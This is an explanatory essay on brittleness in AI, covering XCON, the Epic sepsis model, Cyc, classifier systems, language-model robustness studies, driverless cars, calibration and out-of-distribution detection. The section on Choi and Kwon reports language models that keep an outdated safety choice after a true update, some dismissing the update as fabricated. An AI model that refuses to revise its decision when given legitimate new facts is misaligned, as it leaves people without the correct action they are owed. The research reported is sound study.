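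Digital responded by starting to write XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. Wright and colleagues report that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital also developed ways of dividing the rules into modules, which let each maintainer specialise in one part. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so their paper can't show how much RIME helped once the system was in use.

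XCON was nevertheless useful to Digital. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was thought to be saving the company $25 million a year. Those figures are second-hand, but Polit also described XCON as an integral part of manufacturing and far superior to the version delivered in 1980. It stayed accurate because Digital paid a trained team to keep rewriting it.

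### Three kinds of distribution shift

A learned model has no rules to rewrite, but its builders fitted it to data from particular places and years. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the cases the model meets in use. Let $x$ be the inputs, such as a patient's test results, and $y$ the outcome, such as whether the patient has a disease. The probability of seeing a given combination factors in two ways:

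$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors:

- **The inputs, $P(x)$.** A hospital starts admitting older patients, but a patient with a given age and given results is as likely to have the disease as before. The model may still do well, unless it saw too few older patients in training to learn the relation for them.
- **The base rate, $P(y)$.** The disease becomes more or less common, while patients who have it look the same as they always did.
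- **The relation, $P(y \mid x)$.** The same inputs now call for a different answer, for example because doctors have redefined the disease.

The last kind of change affected XCON's rules whenever Digital altered how a part had to be mounted. Laws can change in this way too. A program that encoded the British Nationality Act as rules contained no case law, so a court ruling could make its answer wrong even if the text of the Act stayed the same.

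The division is less clean than it looks. By Bayes' theorem, a change in the base rate also changes $P(y \mid x)$, even if sick patients look exactly as before. A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of people with the disease, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it correctly clears 90 per cent of people without it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have the disease. With base rate $p$,

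$$PPV = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1 - p)}$$

If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the test flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 healthy patients. Of the 240 flagged patients, 160 have the disease, so the PPV is 67 per cent. If only 50 have it, the same test flags 40 of them and 95 of the 950 healthy patients. Only 40 of the 135 flagged patients then have the disease, so the PPV falls to 30 per cent.

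Base-rate shift is the easiest kind to repair because nobody has to refit the model. A 67 per cent probability of disease is odds of 2 to 1. The odds of disease before testing fell from 1 in 4 to 1 in 19, so multiplying 2 by 4/19 gives new odds of about 0.42, or a probability of 30 per cent. This works only if someone knows the new base rate and the test inputs are still distributed as before among sick patients and among healthy ones. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the builders need fresh labels. They can't detect such a change from the inputs alone, which is one reason to monitor outcomes after deployment.

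### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. Epic had built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

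Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but it scored 0.63 at Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic replied that in real time the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have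 missed.

Some of the drop to 0.63 occurred because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The study can't show how much of the drop comes from different patients or from decay between 2015 and 2018.

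Later work on the same version found large differences between hospitals, with AUCs in outside validations ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that it correctly identified high-risk patients 87 per cent of the time over a whole stay but only 62 per cent of the time on earlier data. On data from before any treatment or tests, it did no better than a coin toss, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing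 doctors' suspicions* (2024). Much of its apparent skill seems to have come from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. It also replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Each hospital can tune the model on its own past patients.

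*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new and old versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The new version issued the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table gives the new version's results with the alert threshold set at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

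| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Specificity | Alerts that were right (PPV) | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth, a public-service hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less common among its patients. With the same specificity and Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. The thresholds also differ a great deal between hospitals. Michigan and Emory had both tuned the model locally, but Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37.

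The new version still produces a lot of false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the analysis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

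### How fast do models decay, and does retraining help?

The Epic studies don't show how fast the model's performance decays. Measuring that would require keeping a model unchanged at one hospital, testing it every year against the same definition of sepsis, and running a regularly retrained copy for comparison. An investigation by the news site STAT came closer. It found that the predictive value of Epic's model had dropped significantly over time, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*.

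*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) complicates that finding. It notes that the old version's weights never changed. By 2023 they were therefore based on data at least eight years old, yet the model still scored 0.84 at the best of the four sites, slightly above the top of Epic's original range, and 0.65 at the worst. A hospital would learn more about an old model by testing it on local patients than by knowing the model's age.

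Some evidence suggests that retraining restores performance, but other changes could explain the improvement. The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at all four sites, each of which had tuned it on local data. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and Wong, Currey and colleagues had no untuned copy of the new version for comparison. Their data began as soon as each site switched over, so they couldn't determine how well the tuning lasts.

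A model in use can also distort the data used to test or retrain it. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks correct partly because of the care it prompted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and the old version had already been issuing alerts at every site. A hospital that retrained the model on such records would risk fitting it partly to the effects of its own alerts.

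### Editing a rule versus refitting a model

When an expert objected to one of XCON's configurations, McDermott could find the rule responsible, ask what was wrong with its conditions, and correct it or split it in two. The change was small, and anyone who knew the language could read it. It could still have effects elsewhere, as the cabling example shows, but an engineer could trace them one rule firing at a time.

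Retraining takes far less of a specialist's time, since nobody has to explain what has changed. But fitting minimises the total error, so any weight or tree in the model can change, and the total can fall even when the model improves for one sort of patient and gets worse for another. Reading the new model rarely helps, especially when it consists of hundreds of a vendor's trees. The practical check is to run the old and new versions on the same held-out cases and examine those where the answer changed, much as MYCIN's builders reran old cases after each new rule.

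Retraining also has to wait for examples. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, a small hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would see only about 90 cases in that time. Digital's engineers could write a rule for a new disk drive before anyone had ordered one, whereas a model fitted to past orders could not have learned about the drive until someone had correctly configured the first orders by hand. The learned model has the advantage over rules when a change goes unannounced. If patients or treatments shift gradually and the hospital records outcomes reliably, retraining can pick up a pattern that no specialist has noticed.

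## Broad knowledge as a remedy, from Cyc to language models

XCON's engineers could write rules for a new disk drive because they knew it was coming, but Douglas Lenat wanted a program that could cope with situations nobody had foreseen. In September 1984 he started the Cyc project at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas, to write down the everyday knowledge that McCarthy thought expert systems lacked.

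### The argument for Cyc

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) starts from how people handle surprises. When a specialist's own knowledge doesn't apply, she falls back on something more general. This may be a fact from an encyclopedia, common sense that an encyclopedia leaves unstated, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, or an analogy with an unrelated subject. For example, a doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an invading army and try to contain it. General knowledge is less powerful than expertise, so people use it reluctantly, but some of it nearly always applies. Lenat and his colleagues hoped that a program with enough of it would get gradually worse outside its specialty instead of failing outright.

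Lenat and his colleagues also expected broad knowledge to make Cyc easier to extend. Someone entering an article on Britannia metal could copy the existing entry for pewter and change what differed. Cyc could make some of the additions itself by analogy. If the knowledge base had a rule about using infiltrators against an enemy but no medical counterpart, Cyc could generate one by replacing soldiers with bacteria and weapons with drugs.

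The weakness of reasoning by analogy is that almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect. Lenat and colleagues gave the example of juries and doughnuts, which both come in twelves. They expected to need many separate rules of thumb for deciding which analogies to pursue, and conceded that their ideas about analogy might not work on a large scale.

### How Cyc could work out exceptions

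Cyc originally stored each concept as a frame, which is a record with named slots. The frame for coke, the fuel, had slots for its colour (grey), its ingredients (mostly carbon) and its use (smelting). Each frame inherited facts from the more general frames it was linked to. The team moved each fact up to the most general frame where it still held. Most of what they first wrote about irrigation was true of transporting anything, so the irrigation frame kept little more than its pipes, ditches and energy sources.

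The 1985 article shows how broad knowledge could help with a medical rule which says that if a patient answers yes when a doctor asks "Do you have X?", then the patient has X. The rule looks sensible to a human reader, who knows what doctors, patients and questions are. A conventional expert system lacks that knowledge and would work just as well if the rule's terms were meaningless codes. When the rule fails because a patient lied, someone has to notice and add an exception by hand.

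Cyc would get the exceptions in four steps:

1. The expert links "asked in interview" to an existing frame, Querying.
2. Querying inherits from the frames for communicating and remembering, so Cyc can assemble a script of what happens when one person questions another.
3. Some of these frames list conditions for success. The listener has to understand the message, the speaker has to want to convey it, and the memory has to be accurate.
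4. Cyc negates each condition, which gives it a list of ways the interview can go wrong.

The result is six exceptions, including that the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to answer truthfully or remembered wrongly. Nobody had entered any of them as facts about medical interviews. Cyc could also mark some as unlikely. For instance, a doctor probably isn't trying to mislead a patient, because doctors provide a service to patients.

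On paper, this was a real advance on the rules in MYCIN. However, a list of what can go wrong doesn't show whether any of it has gone wrong with this patient. Cyc would also need facts about embarrassment and the law to flag an answer about drug use, but not one about a sore knee, as a possible lie. The list is also never complete, as Lenat and colleagues acknowledged, because each step in a script has smaller steps that can fail. For example, a deaf patient might not hear the question, and the doctor might take silence for "I don't know".

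### What happened to the forecast

The Cyc project planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, chosen to be as different as possible, along with everything their writers assumed readers already knew. The article on coke, for example, omits the fact that people run an industrial process only if its products are worth more than what goes in. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add about 30,000 more articles between 1988 and 1993, mostly by copying and editing.

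Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported that Cyc had about half a million entries. He expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he predicted, it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994". He had some grounds for optimism, since each new fact was taking less work to enter as the basic concepts began to recur.

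Frames soon proved too limited. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains that a general system has to represent more or less anything people say to each other, including statements about what somebody wants. By the late 1980s the builders had switched to CycL, a language based on formal logic, and Cyc drew conclusions much as a theorem-proving program does. According to the same paper, people built Cyc by identifying each useful axiom and writing it by hand. Learning from text had not replaced that work almost thirty years after Lenat's joke deadline.

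By 2019 Cyc had millions of facts and more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. In an outside assessment, *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) still concluded that no robust system with general common sense had come out of this line of research. They compared such programs to calculators, because the user supplies the facts and the question, presses a button and gets an inference. Nothing in the program determines when an unexpected event calls for background knowledge, or which of the millions of facts to try first.

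That is an informed judgement about Cyc's design, but a direct experiment would have been more convincing. The 1985 plan included connecting Cyc to expert systems. Running an expert system with and without Cyc, on cases the system's builders had not planned for, would have tested Lenat's hypothesis fairly well.

### Holland's proposal to learn the rules

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, agreed that expert systems were brittle but disagreed about the cure. In *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) he proposed using what he called classifier systems, programs that learn their rules by trial and error.

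Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, explains the standard version. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the program starts with random rules whose conditions can include a wildcard, #. The condition 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. All the rules that match an input compete by making bids:

$$\text{bid} = \beta \times \text{specificity} \times \text{fitness}$$

Specificity is the fraction of the condition that isn't wildcards, fitness reflects how much reward the rule has earned, and $\beta$ is a small constant. If $\beta = 0.1$, a rule with condition 1#1 and fitness 60 bids 4, while a rule with condition 101 and fitness 30 bids 3. The program picks a winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win. XCON's engine would always have chosen the more specific rule, but here a general rule can beat a more specific one that has earned less reward.

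Many tasks give a reward only at the end. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) describes the difficulty as deciding which early rules deserve credit for "setting the stage" for a later success. In his solution, each winning rule passes its bid to the rules that acted just before it, and any reward from outside goes to the rule that acted last. Over many runs, the reward moves back to the start of the chain. The program also occasionally combines parts of its fitter rules, makes a few random changes, and replaces weaker rules with the results.

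Broad rules serve as defaults when no special case applies. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in *Adaptive Computation*, quote Holland's view that competition among rules is "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty". Holland's approach resembles Lenat's idea of a general fallback, except that nobody has to write the fallback down.

It worked on a modest scale. In 1983 Goldberg trained a system with 60 rules to control a gas pipeline and detect leaks, and it became effective after about 1,000 days of simulated operation. But Bull reports that Holland's full design was complicated and hard to make perform as he had envisaged. A simplified version from 1994 added a way to handle gaps by creating a new rule when no existing rule matches an input. The program picks the new rule's action at random, though, and can evaluate it only after trying it. That is acceptable in a simulated pipeline but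 not when treating a patient with an unfamiliar disease. Forrest and Mitchell note that other methods of learning from reward have since become more popular.

### A fallback learned from text

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues considered giving Cyc an encyclopedia in electronic form, but rejected the idea because AI programs of the time could extract almost nothing from raw text. Language models can extract knowledge from raw text without frames or hand-written axioms.

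A language model is a learned model that predicts text. Its builders split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position $t$ the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make this total small:

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Each position adds 0.69 to the total loss if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. The text supplies the labels, so nobody has to annotate it, and the builders can use far more examples than a team of specialists could write. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, suggest a billion tokens of training text as the minimum for calling a language model large.

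A language model can't reliably predict the word that follows "Cholera can kill within hours through loss of" unless its weights somehow connect cholera with fluid. Predicting sentences about embarrassment, warfare and blast furnaces requires similar connections. Because the same weights handle every subject, patterns from loosely related text still influence the answer when a question doesn't closely resemble anything in the training text. This is roughly the fallback that Lenat wanted, though he wrongly assumed that people had to build a large knowledge base before a program could learn much by reading.

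McCarthy's cholera example is a poor objection to language models because the advice MYCIN omitted is in standard textbooks. Feldman and colleagues' comparison with DXplain supports the same conclusion for harder cases, but it doesn't show how language models would handle diseases that medical texts barely mention.

Lenat and Feigenbaum described the limits of an expert system's competence as "steep descents into complete incompetence". Rogers and Luccioni agree that language models have largely got rid of these steep descents, but argue that the models are brittle in another way, because small changes in a question can produce a very different answer. Their evidence came from GPT-4 and earlier models, which are now several generations old, but three later studies tested newer models.

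### The same question in different words

In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) chose a task so simple that any mistake would be interesting. They asked language models whether a short list contained a given item, for example whether the set of Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs and Spades contained "North". They put 22 sets of four words or numbers in every possible order and phrased the questions in 2,880 ways, some in English and some as short pieces of Python code. Each of seven models received 8.7 million questions. The models were four versions of Meta's Llama and one each of Mistral, Qwen and Phi, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

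Accuracy ranged from 94.7 per cent for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 99.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B. The models still gave roughly 800,000 wrong answers, and the errors were not entirely random. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" was not in a list of Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped. Five of the seven models were also more likely to report that a missing item was present if it was related to the items in the list. Given the three suits other than Diamonds, for instance, they would wrongly report that Diamonds was in the list more often than they would an unrelated word.

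The prompts told the models to answer in a single word, which left no room to work through the list. All seven models were available by early 2025, and none was a frontier model. So the study is good evidence of how small and medium-sized models of that period answered without reasoning, but it can't show whether a current frontier model would make the same mistakes.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, alongside Llama and Qwen. They altered standard test questions without changing the right answer, by adding typos, deleting minor words, inserting spaces or quotation marks, adding irrelevant context or rephrasing the question. People and a language model checked a sample of the alterations and found that 99.8 per cent preserved all the crucial information. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points,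 under the most damaging alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and word changes | Extra characters around the question | Added context | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

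These are the worst cases within each category, so a typical alteration does less harm. The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 21 per cent, is close to the result for the small Llama model with extra characters but far from typical of the commercial models. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but made it only slightly less sensitive to the word-level changes, cutting the average fall from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

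Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{average score per question}) + \operatorname{average}(\text{variance within a question})$$

If a model gets one question right in all ten wordings and another in only five, wording accounts for 0.125 of the total variance of 0.1875, so the model's brittleness score is 67 per cent. Most of the open-weight models scored around 50 per cent, and the commercial models scored more than 25 per cent.

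Even a very reliable model can have a high score on this measure. A model that answered 100 questions, each worded ten ways, and made one mistake would score 90 per cent because its only error depended on wording, even though 999 of its 1,000 answers were correct. The falls in accuracy are a better guide to what users would experience.

These studies measured brittleness in a slightly different sense from McCarthy's, because a question with a typo, or a list of four card suits, is well within a language model's intended scope. The model answers most versions of a question correctly and a few incorrectly, and a user would have trouble guessing which ones it will get wrong.

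### When new facts should change the decision

Common sense also involves changing one's mind when circumstances change. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested this on twelve models, four of them commercial products from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then the same question with an update that made a different answer correct. The test included 351 safety dilemmas, such as how to allocate a scarce resource in an emergency, and 200 questions about everyday facts and social situations. Choi and Kwon counted how often a model that was right at first kept its original answer after the update.

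| Model | Kept the outdated choice, safety | Kept the outdated choice, everyday |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 32.4% | 15.1% |

The everyday column tests McCarthy's complaint more closely, and its results are better than his account of expert systems would suggest, though hardly perfect. Every model did worse on safety, and missing knowledge doesn't explain most of the safety failures. Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict what the outdated action would lead to, and the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 failures. In written explanations, most models rejected a whole type of action regardless of the situation. These findings resemble Brachman and Levesque's criticism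 of Cyc, because a system can have the relevant fact and still not use it at the right moment.

Some of this apparent stubbornness may be reasonable caution. Anyone can type a false update, and a model that accepted every one would be easy to manipulate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of its 21 analysed explanations. When the researchers labelled updates as unverified, Gemini's rate rose from 17.2 to 78.1 per cent. The researchers counted all of these as failures because they had stipulated that the updates were true.

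The source of the information made a large difference. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 further scenarios in which the update came from a sensor or monitoring program. In one, heavy disk activity on a file server looks like routine archiving, so waiting for a colleague is sensible. Then a monitor reports that a process has scrambled over 4,000 files in 90 seconds, so someone should stop it at once. Models from six families rarely kept the outdated choice in these scenarios, and most of their failures were in one of the less serious ones. The 32 per cent average therefore probably overstates the problem for a model connected to trustworthy instruments, although 24 scenarios are too few to be sure.

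None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The error rates they report are for particular models given particular instructions, and a newer model might do much better.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have to respond physically to unexpected events within seconds. Brachman and Levesque used them to illustrate brittleness, arguing that the cars made silly mistakes because they had no common sense to fall back on. Driverless cars have entered road works and obstructed emergency crews. Yet Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

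Both can be true because an average gives most weight to common situations. Let $f_i$ be the share of miles driven in situation $i$ and $r_i$ the crash rate there. The overall rate is

$$R = \sum_i f_i r_i$$

In an invented example, human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, whatever the conditions. A driverless car has 0.15 per million miles on ordinary roads, which make up 99.9 per cent of its miles, and 30 per million in the strange situations that make up the rest. Its overall rate is 0.999 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 30, or about 0.18. The car therefore has 82 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but 30 times as many in strange situations.

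We don't know how often driverless cars fail in unusual situations, and a few incidents don't establish that the rate is high. But it makes sense that they would fail in different situations than people do. People cause many crashes by driving drunk, tired or distracted, none of which affects a computer. On the other hand, almost any sober driver understands that a line of police cars holding back traffic means nobody should go through.

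Injury statistics also miss some of these failures. If a car drives into road works and nobody is hurt, the incident isn't counted as an injury crash, even though a car among road workers is dangerous. Cars running the same software may also all misread a road closure in the same way, whereas if one human driver misreads it, the next will probably get it right.

A good average is still a strong reason to allow the cars where they earned it.

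## Detecting cases a system was not built for

A driverless car that recognised a road closure as unusual could slow down and ask a person for help, even if it couldn't work out what the police were doing.

A rule-based program can reject a word it doesn't know, as MYCIN did with new bacteria, by comparing the word with a list. It can't detect an unfamiliar situation this way because nobody lists the combinations of findings the builders had in mind, and just twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a million combinations.

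Builders of learned models can also use the probability that usually comes with a model's output, and they can compare new cases with a large collection of past ones.

### Confidence far from the training data

A typical classifier computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible answer $k$. It then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

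The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. In an invented example, a model diagnoses a disease from one blood measurement, $x$. Every patient in the training data had a reading between 0 and 10. The logit for "disease" is $x - 5$ and the logit for "no disease" is always 0. A patient with a reading of 7 gets logits of 2 and 0, so the model predicts disease with 88 per cent confidence. Then the instrument breaks and records 50. The logits are now 45 and 0, so the model predicts disease with a confidence that rounds to 100 per cent.

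Softmax only scores the answers relative to each other, and the probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the answers makes sense. A straight line fitted to data between 0 and 10 also continues indefinitely beyond that range, so the model becomes more confident the further a reading is from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of neural networks becomes highly confident on inputs far enough from the training data. ReLU networks consist mostly of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. They divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. An input that moves outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, in almost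 every direction, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing and confidence approaches 100 per cent. The proof requires only a very mild condition on the network's weights.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Networks have still made confident predictions on images unrelated to their training data. Hein and his co-authors reduced the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising the network for confident predictions on them. This also made the network less confident on unrelated real images, while its accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

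### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured calibration by sorting $n$ predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence, with larger bins counting for more:

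$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80 per cent. It makes another 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, which is also 60 per cent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

When classifying small photographs into 100 categories, an old five-layer network was well calibrated. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues traced this partly to the training loss, which depends on the probability given to the right label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got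 worse, so a builder who cared only about accuracy would have kept training.

Temperature scaling repairs much of this damage after training. The builders divide every logit by the same number $T$, called the temperature:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

They choose the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. An overconfident model needs a $T$ above 1. With logits of 3 and 0, the model is 95 per cent confident, and a temperature of 2 reduces that to 82 per cent. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective on most of their data, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still used it as its main baseline.

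Temperature scaling does not help with the broken instrument. A temperature of 2 turns logits of 45 and 0 into 22.5 and 0, and the confidence still rounds to 100 per cent. The method relies on new cases resembling the held-out ones, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

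A calibrated model may not be useful. If 7 per cent of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 7 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A more direct approach is to measure how far a new case is from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the training cases' mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together:

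$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

With a single measurement, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the blood readings had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 7 would be one standard deviation away and the faulty reading of 50 would be 22.5 away, so the fault would be easy to detect. With several measurements, the distance can also be large for unusual combinations of values. A height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 50 kilograms are each unremarkable among adults, but very few adults have both.

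*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes an alternative that uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. The method doesn't assume that the data cluster neatly around a mean, and when $k$ is above 1, a single outlier in the training data can't make an unusual case look familiar.

For images, both methods usually measure distance between features (the numbers a network computes internally) rather than between pixels. The features contain only what the network learned to extract. A network trained to tell emphysema from asthma might ignore signs of a patient's age, and the detector could then fail to flag a child's scan as unusual.

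Energy methods work from the logits instead. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input. Logits of 10 and 7 give the same 95 per cent confidence as logits of 3 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences. Their energies are about −10 and −3, so energy keeps information that softmax throws away. *ETran* (2023) makes the link explicit: the logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal.

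Liu and Owens (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared energy and confidence scores on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. They set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. Using energy instead of confidence lowered that share by about 18 percentage points on average.

That is a large improvement for ordinary photographs, but energy can fail for the same reason as confidence. The blood reading of 7 has an energy of about −2 and the faulty reading of 50 has one of −45, so the detector would rate the faulty reading as much more familiar. Hein and colleagues had already warned that no method that uses only a ReLU network's output could identify such inputs.

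Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. If one patient in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, staff will see about 50 false alarms for each real one.

### When to abstain

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

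$$p - (1 - p)L > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

If a mistake loses three points, the confidence threshold for answering is 75 per cent. Raising it reduces errors but also coverage, the share of cases the model answers. At 75 per cent, a calibrated model with 95 per cent confidence in 50 cases, 80 per cent in 30 and 55 per cent in 20 would answer 80 of the 100 cases.

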